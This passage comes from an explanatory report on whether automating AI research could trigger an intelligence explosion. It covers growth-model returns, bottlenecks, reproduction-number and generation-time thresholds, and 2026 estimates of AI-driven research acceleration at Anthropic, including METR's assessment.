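Some authors use the letter r for λ/β. They include Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, who call it the returns to research effort. Both quantities equal one when λ equals β, so they always agree about whether progress accelerates, but they are otherwise different numbers. The conversion is

exponent = 1 + β × (λ/β − 1)

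If λ/β is 1.5 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2, and a hundredfold rise in A multiplies the growth rate by about 2.5. If β is only 0.1 and the ratio is unchanged, the exponent is 1.05, and the same rise in A multiplies the growth rate by about 1.25. Mistaking the ratio of 1.5 for the exponent would give a factor of 10 in both cases.

The ratio λ/β is popular because it is easier to estimate than λ and β separately. When A and research labour both grow at steady rates, Jones's equation implies that λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by that of research labour. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the resulting test, in which returns are large enough for AI labour to produce an explosion if algorithms have improved faster than research effort has grown. Steady growth rates determine only the ratio, so calculating how fast the acceleration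 would be also requires a value for β, which has to come from other evidence or a guess.

### Other sectors and reinvested money

The model so far includes only a software feedback loop and holds computing power fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, extends the model to many sectors in which research in one makes research in the others more productive. Better software might help engineers design chips, for example, and better chips might speed up software research.

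Two sectors can accelerate together even if each would slow down on its own. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software or chips lowers that sector's own growth rate by 0.2%, because ideas get harder to find, but raises the other sector's growth rate by 0.3%. If both improve by 1%, both growth rates rise by 0.1%.

Davidson and colleagues also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for further research. In the simple equation, this means that C grows with A. Without this loop, if λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, r is 0.9 and progress slows. If every 1% rise in A also paid for 0.5% more computing power, AI labour would rise by 1.5% instead of 1%, and r would be 1.1.

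They find that growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the technological and economic feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, with all software research and 5% of research in other sectors automated, the model reaches a singularity within six years.

The six-year figure depends on that automation, which the simulation assumes, and on the equations continuing to hold at growth rates no economy has ever had. Because economic growth funds more research in the model, its singularity isn't evidence that software alone could accelerate on fixed computing power. The additional loops may also be slow. Chan and colleagues note that companies can put improved AI back to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, so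 six years doesn't allow many rounds of hardware improvement.

### Whether returns would last

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement could continue fast enough for long enough to produce a singularity, partly because good ideas become harder to find. There is plenty of evidence for this outside AI. Chan and colleagues recount that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed much more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress.

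The historical slowdown doesn't refute the growth model, because β already accounts for it. When people do all the research, the exponent is 1 − β, which is below one for any positive β, so Jones's equation predicts a slowdown. The effect of automating research depends on whether the extra labour from AI, with its exponent λ, would outweigh β. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson think it probably would. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they compare the pace of software progress with the growth of research effort, using the number of human researchers as a stand-in for effort, and find that software has probably improved faster.

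That is a reasonable answer to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but a weaker answer to the worry about how long the returns would last. A ratio fitted to past progress is an average over the improvements researchers have already made, and some of those can't be repeated. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. The model assumes that β stays constant through every further hundredfold rise in A, but past data can't show that it will.

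λ raises a similar difficulty. Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading company could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if AI reached expert level at today's running costs. Those companies now employ thousands of people. Millions of AI researchers might coordinate better than people do, or they might mostly repeat each other's work, and the historical record of human research teams doesn't cover anything so large.

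### Experiments, data and tasks left to humans

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, but the equation above includes only the computing power that runs them. If experiments and labour are strong complements, extra AI researchers are of little use without extra experiments. In the extreme case, a fixed supply of experiments limits the rate of progress, more AI labour adds nothing, and r falls back to 1 − β.

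*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate which case is closer to the truth. In the baseline model, computing power and labour are substitutes, so more researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments. In a second model, which accounts for the growing scale of the most advanced AI systems, they are complements. The answer therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with those systems. Chan and colleagues also leave that question open. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers already extrapolate from very small ones, and AI might improve the extrapolation.

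This also casts some doubt on Eth and Davidson's comparison. Computing power grew along with the number of researchers, and if it contributed to software progress, attributing all of that progress to researchers overstates their productivity.

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly got around this by having models attempt problems and learn from whether the answers are right. The same approach may work in AI research, since an AI can make a change and measure the result, but it is harder to use in biology, where experiments are often slower and noisier.

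Tasks that AI can't do can also limit research output. Suppose that AI can do 90% of research tasks and that AI labour is unlimited. All the human researchers can then move to the other 10%, so each remaining task gets ten times as many people. In Tadepalli's model, if no task can make up for a shortage of another, research output rises at most tenfold. If tasks can partly make up for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the limit is a hundredfold. Either increase is large, but it happens only once. Research output then stays at the limit while ideas keep getting harder to find.

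Progress can still accelerate if the share of tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking fast enough. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. Tadepalli adds that efficiency must also improve fast enough, because automating more tasks spreads the same computing power more thinly. Faster automation can't make up for slow efficiency gains, or vice versa. However, Chan and colleagues point out that there is little evidence about which tasks will stay difficult to automate.

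### What A leaves out

Because A measures efficiency, Ord suggests calling runaway growth in it an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", and says the field has yet to model an intelligence explosion. The substitution L = CA implies that enough weaker researchers can replace a better one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. On the standard assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

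His own model partly solves this problem by separating the tasks AI can do from how efficiently it does them. But within each task, he still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, so an AI that does a task brilliantly counts the same as one that does it adequately at a lower cost.

Ord's view that the efficiency models give a lower bound therefore holds once AI can do every research task as well as a person, as the models he discusses assume, provided that the copies also have the experiments and data they need. Until AI can do every task that well, the standard equation may overstate the growth, because adding copies of an AI that can't do some essential task won't get that task done.

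## The length of the improvement cycle and the limits of short-run data

The growth equation assumes that every improvement in AI goes back into research immediately. In practice, a company has to test an improvement, train a new model with it and deploy that model, which can take months. Such delays can slow the feedback, as they did in the Chicago pile. Two papers from 2026 include this delay in their mathematical models of AI takeoff, which resemble the theory of nuclear chain reactions more closely than the economic models do.

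### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks what happens to a small head start. Suppose a laboratory's AI becomes slightly better at research than it would otherwise have been. The improvement helps to produce the next system, but it also uses up some of the easier discoveries. If the help outweighs the added difficulty, the head start grows from one development cycle to the next. If it doesn't, the head start fades. Burtsev expresses the balance as a reproduction number:

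R = χa/σ

The recursive gain, a, is how much a small rise in AI's research ability would increase the productivity of later research if nothing went to waste. χ is the share of that gain, between zero and one, that remains after losses in the research pipeline. These losses include code that fails review and ideas that nobody has the chips to test. People can stay in the pipeline without lowering χ much if they check and adopt the AI's work efficiently. A fully autonomous system would have a low χ if its output kept failing its tests. Hardening, σ, is the rate at which research becomes less productive as capability rises.

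Burtsev measures capability, x, by the logarithm of how much cheaper AI has made a fixed set of tasks. R therefore generalizes the ratio λ/β from the growth equation. The two are equal if nothing is lost in the pipeline and research gets harder at a constant rate, because a is then λ and σ is β.

More money or more researchers can speed up progress without changing R. They bring improvements back into research sooner, but they also use up the easy discoveries sooner, and in Burtsev's basic model the two effects grow in proportion. The length of the cycle doesn't change the threshold either, although it limits how fast progress can be above it.

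R need not stay above one. Suppose that x is zero today and one at the limit of current research methods, and that σ = 2/(1 − x), so that research gets harder without bound near the limit. With a = 6 and χ = 0.5,

R = 6 × 0.5 × (1 − x)/2 = 1.5(1 − x)

R starts at 1.5 and falls to 1 at x = 1/3, where the acceleration ends by itself with two thirds of the distance to the limit still to go. Capability keeps rising after that, but ever more slowly. A new method could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration, so Burtsev applies this result to a single research paradigm, not to AI as a whole.

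In Burtsev's own simulations, χ rises as AI improves. With a = 6, R climbs from 1.5 to about 2.1, then falls, dropping below one when x is about two thirds. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at x = 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. In this scenario they arrive after 8.4 and 11.1 years, compared with 24 and 96 years without feedback. These dates are only illustrations. He took the 24 years roughly from expert surveys, and he chose a, σ and the path of χ to produce a range of behaviour, because no direct estimates of them exist.

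### How fast a head start can grow

An improvement can't help again until it has come back as a better system. With R = 1.5, a head start therefore grows by at most 50% per cycle. If τ is the length of the cycle in years and a cycle takes six months, the ceiling on its growth rate is

ln R / τ = ln 1.5 / 0.5 ≈ 0.81 per year

which means a doubling in about ten months. This is a limit on the growth of the head start, not of the AI's total capability. Extra chips or researchers can bring the growth closer to the ceiling, but they can't get past it without raising R or shortening the cycle.

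Actual growth may be far below the ceiling. In Burtsev's baseline, capability at first covers one twenty-fourth of the distance to the limit each year. At that pace, his equation gives the head start a doubling time of about eighteen years, even with R at 1.5. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold and notice nothing unusual for a long time.

The maximum growth rate is much lower when the cycle includes hardware. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a construction time of one to three years for a very large data centre. With a two-year cycle and the same R of 1.5, a head start would take at least 3.4 years to double.

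Burtsev also shows that several laboratories can cross the threshold together when none does alone. Suppose, for illustration, that an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.8 comparable improvements at the same laboratory and 0.3 at the other. Each laboratory has an R of 0.8 by itself, but together they have an R of 1.1. Similarly, no lump of uranium in the Chicago pile could have sustained a reaction alone. A company could therefore measure its own R accurately and find it safely below one even though the industry's R is above one.

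In his simulations, three laboratories that share their advances get from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Three that mostly keep their advances to themselves take 6.1 years, even with 25% more effort. He chose these parameters for illustration too, so the comparison shows only that sharing could matter more than effort.

### Why the cycle has to keep shrinking

The other paper, by Ord, asks when a feedback loop with distinct rounds could produce *singular growth*, which would reach infinity at a finite date if the equation held throughout. Ord compares the loop to a microphone too close to a loudspeaker. If the two are thirty metres apart, the noise rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to get back to the microphone. A smooth curve describes this well enough because the steps are so short, but one round of AI improvement may take months or years.

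Each round adds a finite amount, so capability can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth round and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

Capability becomes infinite at a finite date only if the improvements add up without limit and the rounds take a finite total time. Exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. If every round takes a year, capability stays finite at every date, however large each improvement is. Adding the same small amount each round is sufficient when the rounds shorten fast enough. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, don't shorten fast enough, because their total length grows without limit.

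Ord takes his main example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the observation that the cost of computing halved about every four years. Once artificial computer scientists were as numerous as human ones, he reasoned, it would halve every two years. In Ord's simplified version, AI does all the research, and each doubling of computing speed makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and

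2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Solomonoff's own equations were continuous, and the date at which they reached infinity depended on spending. If each year's spending was enough to buy, at the initial price of computing, as much capacity as the whole human computer science community, they reached infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it took 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it took 21.5. He warned that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down.

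Now suppose no round can take less than three months, perhaps because training and testing a new system always takes that long. The first four doublings go as before.

| Months from the start | Computing speed with no minimum | Computing speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 |
| 46.5 | 32 | 16 |
| 48 | infinite | 32 |
| 60 | – | 512 |

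After the fourth doubling, speed doubles every three months, a sixteenfold increase each year. This is ordinary exponential growth, with no singularity. A minimum doubling time of one day or one minute would also remove the singularity, but exponential growth would begin later.

Ord thinks the improvement cycle very likely has some minimum length. An AI can revise the software around a model within seconds, but he expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Replacing the most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. He therefore finds it plausible that the growth rate would rise while AI was shortening the cycle, hold constant at a much higher level (a faster exponential) once the cycle could get no shorter, and later fall as capability approached some limit.

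*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives a reason to expect a minimum cycle length even with unlimited researchers. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of design and testing, each depending on the results of the last. Better tools can let more researchers work in parallel. But if those tools improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research could raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. That might greatly increase the number who can usefully work at once, though not without limit.

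Growth without a singularity can still be extremely fast. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) add a fixed delay to the growth equation and find that A never reaches infinity, but its logarithm is eventually multiplied by λ/β over each delay period. If λ/β is 1.5 and the delay is six months, A would eventually be squared about every ten months, turning a thousandfold improvement into a millionfold one. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would fit into a year, which Ord considers dangerous enough.

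### What a limited run of data can show

Most of the available evidence about AI progress is capability measurements taken over a few years. In Burtsev's model, rapid growth in these measurements isn't enough to show self-amplification, because heavy spending can produce rapid progress with R below one. Slow growth doesn't rule it out either, since amplification can start very slowly, as in the eighteen-year example. Even feedback well below the threshold can make a large difference over time. In Burtsev's weakest scenario, R never exceeds about 0.2, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback.

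In the table for Solomonoff's example, the two columns are identical for the first 45 months. An analyst who fitted a curve to those months could predict a singularity three months away, but could not tell from the data whether the cycle was about to stop shrinking.

Some cases are much harder to tell apart. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, there is no singularity, but if it takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, there is one after about a hundred years. The first million rounds take 14.4 years in the first case and 13.5 in the second. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm that an explosion is under way nor rule it out. Weak growth could later become much stronger, and strong growth could become much weaker. He still counts feedback above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion and feedback below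 it as some evidence against.

A rising growth rate doesn't prove that growth is singular either, as Ord's A log A equation showed. He also gives the example of a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Even if that pattern continued, the capability would never become infinite.

Even when the form of the equation is known, acceleration can take a long time to detect. Li and colleagues consider an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it happens and has to decide whether the rate of improvement is constant or increasing. The observer knows the initial rate and how fast it would increase. If each improvement raises A by 10% and the exponent r is 1.2, their formula implies that the observer needs about 45 improvements to decide with a 5% chance of error either way. A would have grown more than seventyfold by then. With r = 1.05, the observer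 would need about 113 improvements, and A would have grown more than 40,000-fold. Real observers see only published papers, product releases and whatever else companies disclose.

World population fitted an equation of this kind for a long time. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population data and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. As of October 2026, the population is far below that curve.

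### The choice of scale

Chalmers's warning about scales also applies to real measurements of AI. Chess players have Elo ratings, on which every extra 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a given opponent therefore rise exponentially. As Ord points out, the claim that chess programs have improved only linearly depends on the choice of scale.

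This problem affects Burtsev's threshold too. A head start that stays at 10% is constant on his logarithmic scale, so R is one, but it grows in absolute terms as capability rises. The threshold would fall in a different place on a linear scale. Singular growth is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because if a quantity reaches infinity on some date, so does its logarithm.

But some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Suppose that an AI has a 10% chance of making a mistake in each hour of work, and that this chance falls by one percentage point a year. The average time between mistakes is 10 hours at first, 20 hours after five years and 100 hours after nine. After ten years it is infinite, but the graph has this singularity only because the error rate has fallen steadily to zero.

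Ord thinks a widely used measure of AI progress behaves somewhat like this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a system's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer tasks in METR's test. The system could still be poor at other things, such as learning from a few examples, and might be no faster at improving its successor.

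### How close R is to k

The table compares a nuclear pile with Burtsev's and Ord's accounts of AI research.

| | Nuclear pile | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity with a threshold at one | k, the new fissions that each fission causes | R, the surviving recursive gain divided by hardening |
| What gets lost | Neutrons that escape or that other materials capture | Improvements that fail in testing or never reach the next system |
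| Behaviour below one | The reaction dies out | A head start fades, but research continues |
| Generation time | Fixed by the physics of the pile | Different for each loop, and AI may shorten it |
| Unit | A count of fissions | Capability on a chosen scale |

The analogy with a nuclear chain reaction is closest for the threshold and the role of the generation time. Delayed neutrons also have a rough counterpart in the slow loops through chips and data centres. The delays in those loops would slow the whole process if AI research needed them to get R above one, but not if the software loop exceeded one on its own. In the same way, a reactor stops depending on delayed neutrons once prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction.

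Hardening is a bigger difference. The Chicago pile ran so briefly and at such low power that the reaction barely affected its own k, whereas every advance in AI changes R. The Hanford reactor is a better comparison because it produced xenon, which shut it down. But physicists could add xenon to their list of neutron absorbers, and nobody has a comparable list of what will make AI research harder.

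Fermi also had a warning as the pile approached its threshold, because the neutron level rises in proportion to 1/(1 − k). Burtsev's equation similarly implies that, below the threshold, a steady outside boost to research should eventually put capability ahead of its previous path by an amount proportional to 1/(1 − R). In principle, researchers could tell that the threshold was approaching if the same boost produced a larger lead than before. This would be harder than it was for Fermi, whose pile changed only when his group added a layer, because money, chips and staff flow into AI research at rates that change every year.

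Some predictions could still be proved wrong. If researchers estimated a, χ and σ separately and found R above one, a head start should widen over the following cycles, by at most a factor of R per cycle. Ord's expectation of a minimum generation time would look doubtful if the time from one AI system to the next kept falling by a constant proportion, from months to days to hours. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether this was happening.

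Trammell proposes an experiment that is closer to Fermi's small columns. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group made in a fixed time. The results would show the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much that size can change. Fermi had a theory for extrapolating from a small column to a full-sized pile, but nobody yet has one for extrapolating from NanoGPT to the largest AI systems.

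## Measuring whether AI research has passed the threshold

AI research does not yet have an equivalent of Fermi's small columns, so Cunningham and colleagues split the feedback loop into three links and look for published data on each. Their September 2026 calculation depends on some very uncertain inputs, but they state every input, so readers can work out which ones would change the answer.

### Three links in the loop

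Suppose researchers make their algorithms 1% more efficient, meaning that a model of a given ability takes about 1% less computing power to train. The next model is then more capable, a more capable model adds to the laboratory's research effort, and the extra effort makes the algorithms more efficient again. Each link has an elasticity, and the acceleration sustains itself if

(efficiency gained from research effort) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

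This is the threshold from the growth equations, rearranged into quantities that are easier to measure.

The first link is the return to research, or λ/β in those equations, which at steady rates is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. For efficiency, Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. Research effort combines staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for inference, which means running the AI systems that help with research. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of research spending, assuming that laboratories divide their money sensibly. Staff at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. They found no data on research inference, and they settle on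 threefold growth for research effort too, which makes the return to research one.

For the last link, they measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Across models, a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with a rise of about 15 points, or 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase, the unit used in the formula. They assume that a gain in efficiency has the same effect as an equal percentage increase in compute.

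They have almost no evidence for the middle link, from capability to research effort, so they calculate how strong it would have to be.

### A threshold of 15% and an estimate of 9%

With a return to research of one, the condition is

1 × ε × 6.5 > 1, so ε > 0.15

where ε is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index. Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's models, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. In this model Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from one to the other made its research about 15% more productive.

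To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026 with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives

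ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9% a point. The product of the three links is then 0.087 × 6.5, a little under 0.6.

The 9% is probably too high as an average for this period. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Making staff faster also adds less to research effort than it seems to, because it does not increase the number of chips available for experiments.

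However, the threshold concerns the latest point on the index, which may be worth more than the average since early 2025 suggests. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a separate note, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How far the answer moves

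Only the first row of this table comes from the paper. The other rows are calculated from the paper's formula, with the last link kept at 6.5.

| Assumption | Return to research | Gain in research effort per index point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency and research effort both grow 3-fold a year | 1.0 | 8.7% | 0.6 |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold | 2.1 | 8.7% | 1.2 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 8.7% | 0.5 |
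| Research effort grows 5-fold | 0.7 | 8.7% | 0.4 |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold, research effort 5-fold | 1.4 | 8.7% | 0.8 |
| Engineers are twice as productive, not four times | 1.0 | 4.3% | 0.3 |
| Engineers are four times as productive but account for a third of research effort | 1.0 | 2.9% | 0.2 |

Raising the estimate of algorithmic progress from 2.5-fold to tenfold puts the product above one. Ho published the tenfold estimate in February 2026. It covers all algorithmic progress, including the training that follows the initial pass through the data. The 2.5-fold estimate comes from Hans Gundlach and others, who studied only initial training at the largest scale. Published estimates of this one input therefore put the product on both sides of the threshold.

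Faster growth in research effort, by contrast, lowers the estimated return to research. If laboratories needed five times as much effort each year, instead of three, to make the same progress, each unit of effort produced less. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because inference is probably still a small part of research spending, and because their efficiency estimate dates from before the surge. The second reason doesn't apply to Ho's 2026 estimate, so combining it with threefold growth in research effort may overstate the return by ignoring extra inputs that produced some of the progress.

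The tenfold figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the calculation. Training compute has historically grown four- or fivefold a year. If each 2.7-fold increase in compute or efficiency adds 6.5 points to the index, that growth and a tenfold gain in efficiency would together add about 25 points a year. With a threefold gain in efficiency, the total would be about 17. Claude gained 16 points between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, over more than a year. So either efficiency grew by less than tenfold, or training compute hardly grew, or a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds fewer than 6.5 points. In the last case, the product would fall again.

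The 6.5 estimate has another weakness. Gundlach and others found that algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, so some of the best ideas may help only when companies also build bigger models. With training compute fixed, as the test for self-sustaining acceleration requires, better algorithms might then add less capability than the regression suggests. Cunningham and colleagues counter that researchers have looked for ideas that work at large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing, and that they might look for different ideas if it stopped.

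The paper also describes a second way to estimate the middle link, without a staff survey. A comparison of the costs of training and running models implies that one point on the index is worth 15% to 30% more AI workers. If laboratories spend sensibly, multiplying this by inference's share of research spending gives ε. For ε to reach 0.15, inference would have to make up half of research spending if a point is worth 30%, and all of it if a point is worth 15%. Even an ε of 0.087 would require a share of at least 29%. If the share is as low as Cunningham and colleagues suspect, the feedback is weaker than their main estimate. But this method relies on an out-of-date comparison that combines two separate studies.

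### Returns and bottlenecks

Other researchers have estimated the return to research from historical data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho (2024), along with Eth and Davidson's report. Both suggest that past progress in software would not have kept accelerating without the added feedback from AI labour.

The estimated return to research depends heavily on what counts as research effort. If only staff count, and their number grows two- to threefold a year while efficiency grows threefold, the return is between 1.0 and 1.6. If only computing power for experiments counts, and it grows 3.3-fold a year, the return is about 0.9.

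Whitfill and Wu's two models give conflicting results on whether labour can replace experiments. Both rely on changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, since a laboratory that can easily replace one with the other should buy more of whichever gets cheaper. In the later paper they co-wrote, Whitfill and Wu call the findings inconclusive. This uncertainty affects the middle link because, if experiments are the bottleneck, ε will fall as AI workers multiply, and even an accurate measurement today might soon be out of date.

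METR has run something close to the experiment that Trammell proposed. In July 2026 Cunningham and three others had AI agents try to make NanoGPT train faster, and measured how the gains grew with spending. The agents found some improvements cheaply but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Based on interviews with the people who work on NanoGPT, METR estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, with much less sign of a plateau. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one small model, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general, but it suggests that buying more inference may soon stop helping.

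Results look far more impressive in a test that Anthropic runs on its own models, which have to speed up the training code of a small language model. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Automating AI Research* that the average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, while a person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold one. The starting code helps explain the gap between the two results. Anthropic measures the gain over unmodified code, where there is plenty to fix, but people had already spent a long time optimising NanoGPT. Clark also cites PostTrainBench, in which AI agents train a small model further to improve its scores. The best agents reached 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions that human teams had released.

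### What Anthropic reports about itself

Tests like these measure what AI can do on a set task. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reasonably argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that measuring that requires evidence from inside AI companies. Anthropic has published more of this evidence than most.

In one comparison with human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better research decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. The lines of code that each Anthropic engineer merged per day also rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, however, and some of the extra output has to wait for human review, which The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports had become the new bottleneck.

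Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index in September 2026 of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. The index uses a six-level scale, devised by Epoch AI, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous.

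Claude also produced the ratings. One Claude agent searched internal messages and documents and identified about 15,000 research activities, a second investigated how staff and AI had done the work, and a third placed each activity on the scale (Vlădescu, 2026, *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante*, citing a Wall Street Journal report). Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that no standard method exists (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*). Outsiders can't see the messages, so they can't check whether a different rater would agree.

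The index's 26% can't be put into the growth equation as the share of research that AI does, because the index counts activities and the equation requires a share of the labour that produces advances. A quarter of the activities could account for much more or much less than a quarter of the progress. The index's rapid rise indicates the direction of change, but it doesn't provide a value for ε.

Anthropic also has a more direct measure, which is how much faster its models improve. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an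 acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

### METR's outside assessment

METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the models' scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

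Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR's main doubts were that the index may overstate the real improvement, because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the baseline period. Allowing for such problems, METR put the overall acceleration between 1.3-fold and threefold. It found that researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, but saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

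METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

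A doubled pace does not require feedback above one. Suppose every gain in capability leads to a further gain 0.47 times as large, which leads to another, and so on. The total is

1 + 0.47 + 0.47² + … ≈ 1.9

If outside inputs keep growing steadily, feedback of 0.47 would therefore speed up capability growth until it levelled off at 1.9 times the rate without feedback. The September estimate of just under 0.6 would give a factor of about 2.3. METR's result is thus roughly what feedback well below the threshold would produce, but it doesn't rule out stronger feedback. A growth rate takes time to settle, so a near-doubling within a year could be the start of a larger increase.

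The assessment also did not hold outside inputs fixed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but a laboratory can also accelerate by buying more inference and running more AI workers. In the model, the extra inference would be a purchased input however much of the work AI was doing, so acceleration due to AI would not necessarily be self-sustaining.

In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A twelvefold gain spread over 16 index points would be almost exactly 15% a point, but the newest internal models presumably score more than 16 points above 3.7 Sonnet, which would lower the average gain per point. And if staff are 12 times as productive while the models improve only about twice as fast, most of the gain is not translating into faster model improvement.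 The comparison with Mythos 5 is more worrying, because staff had reported about half the gain with that model a few months earlier. If research effort had doubled between two models less than 4.5 points apart, ε would have been above the threshold for that step.

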